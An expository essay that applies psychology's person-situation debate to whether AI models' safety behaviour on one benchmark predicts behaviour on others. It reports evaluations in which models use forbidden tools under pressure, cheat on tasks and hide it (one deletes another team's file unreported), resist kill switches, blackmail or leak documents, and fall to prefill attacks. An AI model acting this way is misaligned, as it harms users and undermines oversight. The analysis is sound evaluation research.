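Dividing consistency by stability gives M / (M + C) for any n, so each column of the table gives an estimate of this ratio. The estimate is 0.08/0.29, or 0.28, for single occasions and 0.13/0.65, or 0.20, for averages. On these figures, only about a fifth to a quarter of the lasting differences between students in one situation reflected a tendency they carried into the others. The invented example, with variances of 0.2 for general tendency and 0.8 for interaction, was therefore close to what Mischel and Peake found in real people.

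With a correlation of 0.65, a student who ranks in the top half for assignments at one time has about a 73% chance of doing so again at another time. With a correlation of 0.13, the same student has about a 54% chance of ranking in the top half for tidiness.

A company that has tried an AI model in the target situation relies on stability over time to predict whether the model will keep behaving the same way. Most buyers who use a published benchmark have only the model's scores from other situations, so they rely on consistency across situations.

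The correlations may differ between AI models and students. The few dozen models in a typical comparison often have similar training data and methods, or descend from the same earlier model, so they could differ little in general tendency, as Anand found among frontier models. Correlations estimated from so few models are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.30 across 30 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60.

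The psychologists Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen argued in 1985 that the Carleton measures reflected several narrower traits rather than a single trait of conscientiousness. If so, two measures of punctuality might correlate well while punctuality and tidiness hardly correlate at all, and an average over all pairs of measures would hide the difference. Evidence from similar situations would then predict behaviour better than one would expect from the average correlation of 0.13, though a broad conscientiousness score would still be a poor guide to any one behaviour.

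Behaviour can also appear more consistent in studies of daily life. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions. Single responses were rarely consistent, but people's mean levels were stable over time and consistent across situations. The situations were broad categories such as work and recreation, much broader than those Mischel and Peake used. A person's average at work covers meetings, solitary tasks, quarrels and coffee breaks, so many of that person's particular reactions to specific settings have already cancelled out.

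### If-then profiles

If only a fifth of the lasting variation within a situation comes from a general tendency, then most of it comes from the interaction between person and situation. Epstein's method averages this interaction away. Mischel objects to treating it as error, and gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to those with power over him, while the other does the reverse. If each keeps to his pattern across repeated observations, the pattern is a fact about him that his average doesn't show.

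Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright looked for such patterns at another summer camp, a six-week residential programme for children with behaviour problems. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe the design. Researchers first had children and staff describe particular campers in their own words and collected the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The team then chose five types of encounter that observers could recognise as they happened:

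- another child teased, provoked or threatened the camper;
- another child made a friendly approach;
- an adult praised the camper;
- an adult gave a warning;
- an adult gave a time out, barring the camper from the group's activity for a while.

Observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. For each type of encounter, the researchers rescaled the children's behaviour so that the average child scored zero. This removed the effect of the situation itself, such as children being more aggressive when teased. Each child's five scores made up a profile. The researchers calculated this profile twice, from two separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two versions for each child. A correlation ignores the overall height of a profile, so being more aggressive than others in every situation would not raise a child's correlation. If children differed only in their general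 tendencies and random noise, these correlations would average zero.

The correlations between the two versions of each child's profile averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk, all statistically significant. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the norm for verbal aggression after a warning from an adult, but below the norm when another child approached in a friendly way. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive when other children were friendly, and not especially aggressive after a warning.

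The researchers repeated the analysis with only the three unpleasant encounters, to check whether these profiles merely separate children who react badly to unpleasant encounters from children who react badly to pleasant ones. The figures for verbal aggression and compliance hardly changed, at 0.48 and 0.45, but those for whining (0.08) and prosocial talk (0.20) were no longer distinguishable from zero.

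These correlations are moderate, and Mischel accepts that much of the variation across situations is random. But noise in the two versions of each profile lowers the correlations, so they probably understate how stable the underlying patterns are. The evidence is stronger for some behaviours than for others. The children studied were in a treatment programme for aggression and poor self-control.

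The profiles may also explain why people seem so consistent to themselves and their friends when studies keep finding that they are not. In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed that people who regard themselves as consistent on a trait really are consistent across situations. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the Carleton data and found that students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest. However, their profiles had a stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost none. People may call someone consistent when that person reacts the same way each time the same thing happens.

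A stable profile is most useful for forecasting when it covers a type of situation rather than a single place. A child's behaviour in the camp's woodworking sessions is of little use for predicting behaviour anywhere else, but the child's reaction to warnings from adults could also matter at home and at school. Mischel and Shoda recommend defining situations by such psychological features so that predictions can extend to new settings. The camp study compared two sets of encounters at the same camp, so it showed that the patterns recur but did not test whether they transfer to other settings.

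### Moments and averages

William Fleeson approached the dispute by recording how people act from hour to hour. In a typical study, participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks and several times a day rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) reports that the typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other, and about as much as the person's emotions did. Nearly everyone acts in both introverted and extraverted ways. But a person's average for one week correlated about 0.9 with their average for another week.

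Later studies do not all find that behaviour varies more within a person than between people. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between people accounted for 48% to 58% of the variance in momentary behaviour on the five traits. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) reports 31% to 55% for daily behaviour and higher shares for inner experiences. For the traits with the clearest figures, people's average inner experiences correlated between 0.93 and 0.96 from one week to the next.

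These shares can be read as correlations between two reports by the same person. An average of 30 reports has a reliability of 0.97 if the share is 0.5, and 0.93 if it is 0.3. Weekly correlations of 0.9 are therefore unsurprising, and are compatible with a great deal of change from moment to moment.

Participants in such diary studies rated themselves, so the variability might have been partly in how they saw their behaviour. They also chose how to spend their time, so someone's average could have been stable because they went to the same parties every week. Fleeson and Law (2015) addressed both doubts in *Trait enactments as density distributions*. They had 97 people each attend 20 hour-long laboratory sessions, in settings the researchers controlled, while 183 observers rated their behaviour.

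The observers' ratings confirmed that behaviour varied more within people than between them. But the participants' averages and other features of their distributions were highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.80. Since the participants could not choose their situations, Fleeson and Law attribute this consistency to the people themselves. It is good evidence that general tendencies exist, but the correlations are between summaries of many observations, and how someone will act in a single session is much less certain.

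### What each side can keep

Fleeson concludes that both sides were right, because they were making claims about different things. Defenders of traits were right that people differ in lasting ways and that trait measures predict how they will act on average. Traits are also linked to outcomes that build up over years, such as career success, marital satisfaction and length of life. But defenders have had to concede that a trait score is a poor guide to what someone will do at a given moment. Their opponents were right that behaviour depends heavily on the situation and that a person's rank in one setting often doesn't carry over to another, though they have had to give up the conclusion that traits do not exist.

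The Carleton data can support both positions. In a 1983 reply to Mischel and Peake, Epstein objected that they had averaged over occasions but not over situations. The 19 measures had an average correlation of 0.13 with one another, so by the Spearman-Brown formula, a single score combining them would have a reliability of about 0.74. A college could use that score with some confidence to identify students who were conscientious on the whole, but a librarian who wanted to know which students would return a book on time would do better to look at their borrowing records.

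Mischel and Shoda compare averages to climate. San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, which is useful to know, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never learn to forecast the weather. Mischel and Shoda also claim that some of the variation around a person's average is itself predictable, which neither side of the original dispute had emphasised. To predict it, a forecaster has to have seen the person in the situation concerned, or in another that the person reacts to in the same way. It is difficult to know which situations a person reacts to in the same way before seeing how the person behaves in them.

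## How AI models' scores correlate from one test to another

Psychologists had to watch children for weeks to find out whether behaviour in one setting predicted behaviour in another. The same study is easier with AI models, because researchers can put every model through the same hundreds of scenarios. Question (a) is whether an aggregate score can help a buyer choose between models for a setting that nobody has tested. It can if the models that behave well in some tests also tend to behave well in the rest.

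### From general ability to general alignment

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain it. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation that scores on many tests share.

Petrova and Burden describe two early attempts to find a general factor in language models. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 cognitive tasks and found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling), none of which dominated. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance.

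Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared scores on 160 standard benchmarks with people's ratings of the same models in conversation. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most ratings. The exceptions included ratings of safety and of how models handled users who tried to draw out dishonest or harmful answers. In these areas, models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings. However, the study covered only four models, all different sizes of Llama 2 Chat, so its correlations mostly show how scores and ratings changed together as one design got larger. The paper also finds that three dimensions underlie the correlations, but scores from four models can never produce more than three.

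These studies were mainly about what models can do. Petrova and Burden looked for a general factor in how models behave.

### Thirty-seven behaviours and one main component

The 904 scenarios in Petrova and Burden's test cover 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and protecting users' privacy. In one sycophancy scenario, a founder wants help polishing the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model points out the problem, the founder replies that Uber lost money for years too. If the model still expresses doubt, the founder claims to have raised $2 million for an earlier company. The model does well if it keeps to its assessment.

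Petrova and Burden averaged each model's scores for each behaviour and correlated every pair of behaviours across the 24 models. They left out 27 scenarios in which every model got the same score. The correlations averaged 0.54 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.94, and about 95% were positive. The average is far above the 0.13 that Mischel and Peake found between students' behaviours in different situations, although each behaviour score here is an average over about 24 scenarios.

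They then used principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted combination of the 37 scores that varies most from model to model, and each later component is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. With only 24 models, some component will look large by chance, so Petrova and Burden ran the same procedure on random numbers. The first component had 22.3 times the variance of a single behaviour's score, compared with 5.3 times at the 95th percentile of the random data. No other component exceeded that threshold.

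Cronbach's alpha for the 37 behaviours was 0.978. When all the parts of a test have the same variance, alpha is simply the Spearman-Brown formula applied to their average correlation:

37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.98

The size of the first component also depends largely on the average correlation. If every pair of behaviours correlated at exactly 0.54, the first component would explain (1 + 36 × 0.54)/37, or 55%, of the variance. So alpha and the 60.2% add little information beyond the average correlation of 0.54. Alpha makes the behaviours look more consistent than the first component does, because it rises with the number of behaviours. If the 37 behaviours correlated at only 0.2, alpha would still be 0.90, but the first component would explain just 22% of the variance.

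### Predicting a thirty-eighth behaviour

Petrova and Burden did not test whether the general score predicts a new behaviour, but their figures allow an estimate. By the formula for predicting one new situation, the average of the 37 behaviours should have a correlation with a 38th of

0.54 × √(37 / (1 + 36 × 0.54)) = 0.73

This assumes that the new behaviour is about as similar to the old ones as they are to one another. The average would then explain 53% of the variance in the new behaviour and reduce forecast errors by about 31%. If scores follow a bell curve, the model with the better average in a randomly chosen pair would also do better on the new behaviour about 76% of the time. Adding more behaviours to the suite would barely help, because the correlation cannot exceed √0.54, which also rounds to 0.73.

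Tests of the same skill don't always agree much better than that. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 models on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A benchmark's average tau with the others in its field ranged from 0.52, for the mathematics contest AIME 2024, to 0.79. If there are no ties, that means 76% to 90% of pairs were in the same order. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, so many pairs should have been easy to separate.

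The estimate of 0.73 is also an average over targets. Principal component analysis gives each behaviour a loading, which is its correlation with the first component. The loadings average 0.74 but differ widely.

| Behaviour | Loading on the first component |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 |
| Power-seeking | 0.74 |
| Safe use of tools | 0.58 |
| Resisting prefill attacks | 0.49 |
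| Following the right instructions when they conflict | 0.43 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) | 0.23 |
| Self-preservation | −0.11 |

Some loadings are low because the scores barely vary. Scores for sandbagging, for example, cluster near the maximum. Average scores for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, ranged from 1.80 to 4.76, so a lack of variation doesn't explain their low loading. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, first in the overall ranking, scored only 3.36 on these attacks. Anthropic's models had the best overall scores, but OpenAI's did better on robustness to attack, by 4.43 to 3.92. A company whose system will face hostile users should give more weight to the robustness scores than to the overall ranking.

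Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading. One of its scenarios includes a question about whether the model would want a kill switch removed. Petrova and Burden suggest that there may be a real tension between an agent's usefulness, which requires persisting with its goals, and its safety, which requires accepting being stopped. But with 24 models, a correlation of −0.11 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the true value could easily be zero. The meaning of the negative sign is also unclear. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that generally well-behaved models show less self-preservation. However, under the paper's scoring rules, a model gets top marks for supporting the kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that generally well-behaved models score slightly worse on self-preservation.

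The clinic that wants a model to answer patients' messages is interested in something narrower than one of these 37 behaviours. Its target is closer to a single scenario, and single scenarios should be harder to predict than averages of 24. The paper does not report correlations between scenarios, but the 0.54 restricts what they can be. Let w be the correlation between two scenarios that test the same behaviour, and b the correlation between two that test different behaviours. Then

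b = 0.54 × (w + (1 − w)/24)

An average score over many other behaviours can have a correlation of at most √b with the score on a single scenario of a new kind. If w is 0.2, b is about 0.13 and the limit is 0.35. If w is 0.4, b is about 0.23 and the limit is 0.48. Petrova and Burden have published their scores for each scenario, so anyone could calculate the true values.

### Where the general factor might come from

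A general factor describes a pattern of correlations but does not show what causes it. The cause affects how far the pattern is likely to extend to new models and behaviours.

The 24 models come from nine developers, which complicates the correlations because models from the same developer tend to score alike. Mistral's three models took the last three places, and Anthropic's three came first, second and fourth. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the models' overall scores, compared with about 35% if the scores were shuffled at random among the models.

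The sample may therefore provide little more information than nine independent models would. For a single correlation of 0.54, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.77 with 24 independent models, and from −0.19 to 0.89 with nine. The average correlation across all 666 pairs of behaviours is more precise than the correlation for any one pair, but every pair relies on models from the same few developers. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they have fewer models than behaviours, which rules out the standard checks on whether a sample is adequate, and they call for replication with more models.

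They also point out that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once. A company that works hard on honesty probably also works hard on protecting privacy and preventing manipulation, so its models would do well on all three even if the behaviours were unconnected inside the model. A buyer may not care which explanation is right as long as developers train for the target behaviour. For a behaviour that no developer has worked on, the general score could be a much worse guide.

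Capability is another possible cause. Suppose that capability, which correlates 0.72 with the general factor, affects each behaviour only through that factor. It would then correlate 0.73 × 0.72, or 0.53, with a typical behaviour, and among equally capable models the correlation between two behaviours would be

(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) = 0.36

The limit for predicting a new behaviour would fall from 0.73 to 0.60. This matters because buyers usually choose between models of similar capability. Still, 0.36 is well above zero, so on these assumptions capability cannot account for the whole factor. Other studies suggest that the role of capability varies between tests. Petrova and Burden cite Ren and colleagues, who found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. They also found that a benchmark of unethical behaviour in text games correlates negatively with capability,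 and that honesty on the MASK test does not correlate with it.

A single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every response. If it favoured a certain style of answer, models that write in that style would score higher on all 37 behaviours, which would raise the correlations between behaviours. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the same transcripts. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.77 and 0.72, and both rated Claude models above the others by a similar margin. Human raters, who scored 50 transcripts, agreed with the judge more closely, at 0.84. These results are good evidence against a bias towards Claude models but weaker evidence against a stylistic bias that all three language models share, and the paper lists shared blind spots among its limitations. The judge and the human raters also tended to give different reasons for their scores. Their agreement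 on which specific failures a response contained was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Choosing between similar models

These correlations cover all 24 models, whose overall scores run from 2.92 to 4.66. Few buyers would consider that whole range. When a comparison covers only models with similar aggregate scores, the correlation between the aggregate and the target falls, which statisticians call range restriction.

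Let r be the correlation in the full group, and let u be the spread of aggregate scores in the smaller group divided by their spread in the full group. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter along its length, the correlation in the smaller group is

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The scatter around the line stays the same, but there is less variation in the aggregate score to set against it. With r = 0.73 and half the spread, the correlation is

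0.5 × 0.73 / √(1 − 0.73² + 0.5² × 0.73²) = 0.47

The share of variance explained drops from 53% to 22%. The formula can also be applied to groups of models in Petrova and Burden's ranking.

| Models compared | Spread relative to all 24 | Estimated correlation with a new behaviour | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 76% |
| The top five | 0.37 | 0.37 | 62% |
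| Ranks 6 to 18 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 61% |

The estimates for the smaller groups are rough. If the best models are close to the maximum on the new behaviour, their scores will scatter less than the formula assumes. But the overall pattern agrees with Anand's results for frontier models. The general factor is much more useful for ruling out bad models than for choosing from a shortlist.

### Capability and knowledge as guides to behaviour

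Two other studies report correlations close to zero, which might seem to contradict a general factor.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents, each given a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions warned against using one of the tools and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the agent received up to twelve messages that put it under growing pressure, such as deadlines or financial losses. The score is the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool at any point. It ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

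Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with ratings from LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety was about 0.10, and they conclude that capability is largely decoupled from safe behaviour. With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. It overlaps with the interval for the correlation of 0.72 between alignment and capability, about 0.39 to 0.88, so the two results may not conflict. The 0.10 correlation relates safety to general quality, so it does not show whether a model that is safe in one test is also safe in another. If capability has little to do with safety, it is harder to argue that a general safety factor merely reflects capability.

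The study's results for separate conditions are better evidence on that point. Its scenarios cover biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or gathering resources. Sehwag and colleagues stress that weaknesses are highly specific to the domain, and the rates do differ a great deal, but the models rank in nearly the same order in each domain. The correlations between domains, calculated from the published scores, range from 0.92 to 0.98.

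| Conditions compared | Average rates of misuse | Correlation across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and cybersecurity | 34% and 55% | 0.92 |
| Forbidden tool has a harmful-sounding or a harmless-sounding name | 47% and 64% | 0.93 |
| No pressure and full pressure | 19% and 47% | 0.68 |

Someone who knew only the biosecurity results could rank the models very well for cybersecurity but would badly underestimate how often they misbehave there. The situation effect is large and the interaction is small, so the averages work well for question (a) and poorly for (c). The conditions also favour a high correlation, because each domain score averages about 200 scenarios or more, all the scenarios pose the same choice between two tools, and the models differ enormously.

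The order is much less stable among the safest models. In biosecurity, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios, o4-mini in 4.3% and o3 in 6.7%. In self-proliferation, the order was reversed: 21.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, 17.4% for o4-mini and 8.8% for o3. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models may do badly on self-proliferation because safety training has not specifically covered it.

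Adding pressure changes the models' ranking more than changing the subject does. The correlation of 0.68 is slightly inflated, because the full-pressure score includes any misuse that happened before the pressure began. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the same misuse rates without pressure, at 3.6% and 3.7%, but their rates under full pressure were 12.2% and 77.8%. Testing them on more scenarios without pressure would not have revealed this difference.

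*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the other near-zero correlation, from tests of 21 models on 3,323 social and moral norms. Some of the norms apply everywhere, such as the ban on torture, and others belong to one culture, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. In one task, the models classified each norm as one kind or the other. In another, they assessed a statement that misclassified a norm, for instance by presenting a universal norm as a local custom. Liang and colleagues counted a response as harmful if the model accepted the mistake or gave further wrong guidance.

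A model's accuracy in classifying norms had a correlation of only 0.09 with its rate of harmful responses, though the confidence interval is again wide, from about −0.36 to 0.50. Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee applying it: six Llama and Mistral models classified at least 97% of the norms correctly but gave harmful responses to between 40% and 42% of the statements. GPT-4.1 was the worst classifier, at 77%, yet had a slightly lower rate of harmful responses, at 38%. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing a rule and applying it. When asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, their 12 models answered "no" in over 99% of cases on average.

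The classification task, like the trait questionnaires that Mischel criticised, measures something other than the behaviour of interest. Behavioural tests could still correlate strongly with one another even though this task fails to predict that behaviour. The failure is, however, evidence against using knowledge tests as a substitute for behavioural ones.

SCOPEBENCH also shows that the format of a question can change which models score well. The Llama and Mistral models that did well at classifying norms directly were among the worst at judging, one country at a time, whether a norm belonged to that country's culture. Llama 4 Maverick attributed nearly a third of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country. The content was the same in both tasks, but a buyer who tested models in only one format could have picked the wrong model for the other.

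### Ordinary chats and staged misconduct

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), from OpenAI, reports much closer agreement between two tests that have little in common. One uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll took 10,000 prompts from it, had 15 models from four developers write new replies, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. The other test is Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates artificial conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight.

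Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. Their rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order on both tests. This agreement is surprising because the WildChat conversations are so mild. About two thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the correlation and say they are unsure which is right. Models may have a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that shapes what they do both in ordinary chats and when the stakes are high. Or Petri's aggregate score may depend heavily on common failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, that also occur in ordinary chats. If so, the two tests' scores correlate because both measure everyday quality, and the correlation is poor evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

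Either explanation is consistent with how averages work, since two broad averages can agree this closely even when both predict behaviour in any one situation poorly. Rankings on single kinds of failure agreed less. When Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with real ChatGPT traffic for five OpenAI models, the average rank correlation within a category was 0.57.

Time probably contributes too, because newer models tended to do better on both tests. Sorting the models by release date alone might put many of the 55 pairs in the right order. Sheahan and Carroll also had to use release dates to infer which models some points in the published Petri chart represented. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Switching to another judge changed the order of only five of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

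### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The newest large comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks include one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

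GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which again suggests that much of the variation is between developers.

Each model's headline figure is the average of its cheating rates in the 25 scenarios, which limits how much the ranking can change from one scenario to another. Astra's 25 rates add up to about 20 percentage points, so it cannot have cheated in more than about 20% of runs in any scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates add up to 1,570 points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, Flash must have cheated more often than Astra in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, in line with their overall order.

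No such guarantee exists for models whose scores are closer together. Gray Swan reports a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, ten times that of Astra. Neon's rates across the 25 scenarios add up to 200 percentage points, so it could have cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or 8% of the time in all 25. A company would only need to avoid Neon for two kinds of task in the first case, but would have good reason to avoid it for most tasks in the second.

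Cheating on small tasks might also be a warning about larger ones, as Cawley (2026) infers in its title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The benchmark's average covers ordinary tasks, so it cannot confirm this. Testing the inference would require the same models' results in high-stakes scenarios, and enough models with similar cheating rates to check whether the correlation holds without the extreme cases.

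## Predicting a model's behaviour in situations left out of the test

The studies so far compared results that researchers already had. A stricter check is to hold some situations back, forecast what a model will do in them, and only then look at the results. Researchers can also use such forecasts to address question (b), in which situations a given model behaves worst. They can't tell this from an average such as Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate.

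A model's results vary across situations because of the situation effect, which all models share, and the interaction between model and situation. A forecaster can estimate the situation effect from other models' results, but needs evidence from the model itself to estimate the interaction.

### The right model or the right situation

Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 methods of forecasting a model's rates in the conditions of each of their nine evaluations. In their test of policy violations, for example, the model works as a customer service agent for an airline, under a policy of about 1,300 words. A simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids, and the booking software would let the agent grant it. Each such task is a condition, and its rate is the share of eight conversations in which the agent breaks the policy. Each forecasting method gives a number for every condition,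 and its score is the correlation between those numbers and the measured rates.

Eight conversations give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar call the highest attainable correlation the noise ceiling. They estimated it by simulating pairs of repeat measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between them, because a test's correlation with what it measures is the square root of its reliability. They kept 93 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, dropping those with a ceiling below about 0.71 and those in which the model's behaviour never varied.

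To avoid tuning their methods to the answers, they divided the conditions of eight evaluations into a development set and a test set. In the knowledge test, for instance, 34 academic subjects went into the development set and 23 into the test set. They chose all prompts and settings using the development set, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the test set once. Of their 13 written expectations, nine held in full, one held in part and three failed.

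| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's rates | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' rates in the same conditions | 0.53 | 18 |
| An analyst model's reading of the model's record in other conditions | 0.30 | – |
| The model's own forecast after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 | 23 |
| The model's behaviour in generated similar scenarios | 0.14 | 20 |
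| The model's own forecast from a general description | 0.04 | 25 |

For the generated scenarios, a language model wrote 25 scripts from a general description of each condition, the model under test played each script twice, and a grader counted how often it misbehaved. A careful buyer would run roughly this test before deploying a model. It was the most expensive method in the study, but it predicted a model's pattern much less well than other models' behaviour in the original conditions did.

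That comparison has two limits. Forecasting from other models' rates requires somebody to have already run those models in the target situation, which often hasn't happened for a private deployment. The gap between the methods is also much smaller on question (c) than on question (b), with forecasts from other models' rates missing by 18 percentage points on average and those from generated scenarios by 20.

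Blandfort and Pawar then estimated how much a forecaster could gain from studying the model itself. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling, the share of the measurable variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (r/c)²

Models find the same subjects hard on the knowledge test, so r was 0.83, close to the ceiling, and the share was only about 4%. The share was about 10% for reward hacking, 62% for PropensityBench, 76% for a test of demographic bias and 97% for the airline agent's policy violations. The airline figure is probably too high because it comes from only seven test conditions per model. In the development data, the correlation between a model's own violations and the other models' average was 0.32, which would put the share between about 80% and 90%.

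The 62% for PropensityBench is consistent with the original study, in which the 12 models ranked in nearly the same order in every domain. The ranking was stable because the models' overall misuse rates were very far apart. Those differences don't help predict which scenarios produce the most misuse in a particular model. The same benchmark can therefore support confident answers to question (a) and leave question (b) largely open.

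A company worried about reward hacking could learn most of what it needs from other models' results in its setting. The airline would need results from the model it plans to use, preferably in the target situation itself. For policy violations, an analyst who read the model's record in other conditions achieved a correlation of only 0.04, and the generated scenarios achieved −0.05. Testing the same conditions again should predict far better, because Blandfort and Pawar kept only cases in which two measurements of the same conditions would correlate at 0.5 or more.

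The generated scenarios did well on one evaluation, Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, which give a model a company's emails and a motive to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. For the seven models with usable results, behaviour in the generated scenarios correlated at 0.56 with behaviour in the originals, compared with 0.30 for the other models' average. Oddly, the correlation fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer could see the original prompts.

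Blandfort and Pawar attribute this result to what the scenario writer copied. When it worked from a general description, it reduced each scenario to its central decision. When it had the full prompts, it reproduced the email inbox but rarely the combination of circumstances that leads models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly all of these imitations of the lethal scenario, although their rates of misbehaviour in the original reached 85%. Blandfort and Pawar proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested. If it is right, a simulation that looks like the target scenario can predict behaviour less well than a cruder one that recreates the same conflict.

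### Replacing the average with a profile

When nobody has run any model in the target situation, a forecaster can try to describe the model and the situation on the same scale. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, does this with one number for the model's ability, θ, and one for an item's difficulty, b. An item is a single question or task. In the common two-parameter version,

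P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0, so a model has a 50% chance of success on an item whose difficulty matches its ability. The positive number a sets how sharply that chance changes around this point. With a = 1, a model of ability 2 succeeds on 88% of items of difficulty 0 and 12% of items of difficulty 4. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the model averages 50%, and using that average to predict its chance of success on any single item gives an error of 38 points.

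Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on the mathematics contest AIME gives the same forecast for the easiest problem and the hardest. To judge forecasts for single items, they use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect forecaster scores 1, while forecasting the average for every item scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

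Item response theory also has trouble with new situations. It usually estimates an item's difficulty from how other test-takers did on it, so it has no estimate for an item that nobody has tried. It also assigns each model a single ability, so the model with the higher ability has better odds on every item. The formula therefore cannot represent Model B, which misbehaved only in code repair.

Zhou and colleagues address both problems by describing tasks directly. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 rubrics to grade a task's demands from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover length and unfamiliarity, which can make a task harder without requiring more skill. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might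 get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A model's results on these questions give it an ability score for each rubric, roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In an example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the task's second demand is 4 and the model's second ability is only 2. For the actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's past successes and failures. Its inputs were the demand levels of each question and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

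A profile of a model's abilities can predict its behaviour better than an average score because it measures separately the abilities that the average combines. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, notes that one model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning. A profile also captures patterns in which models do badly on which tasks. For example, a model that is poor at understanding other minds should do badly on every task that requires this ability, including tasks it has never attempted.

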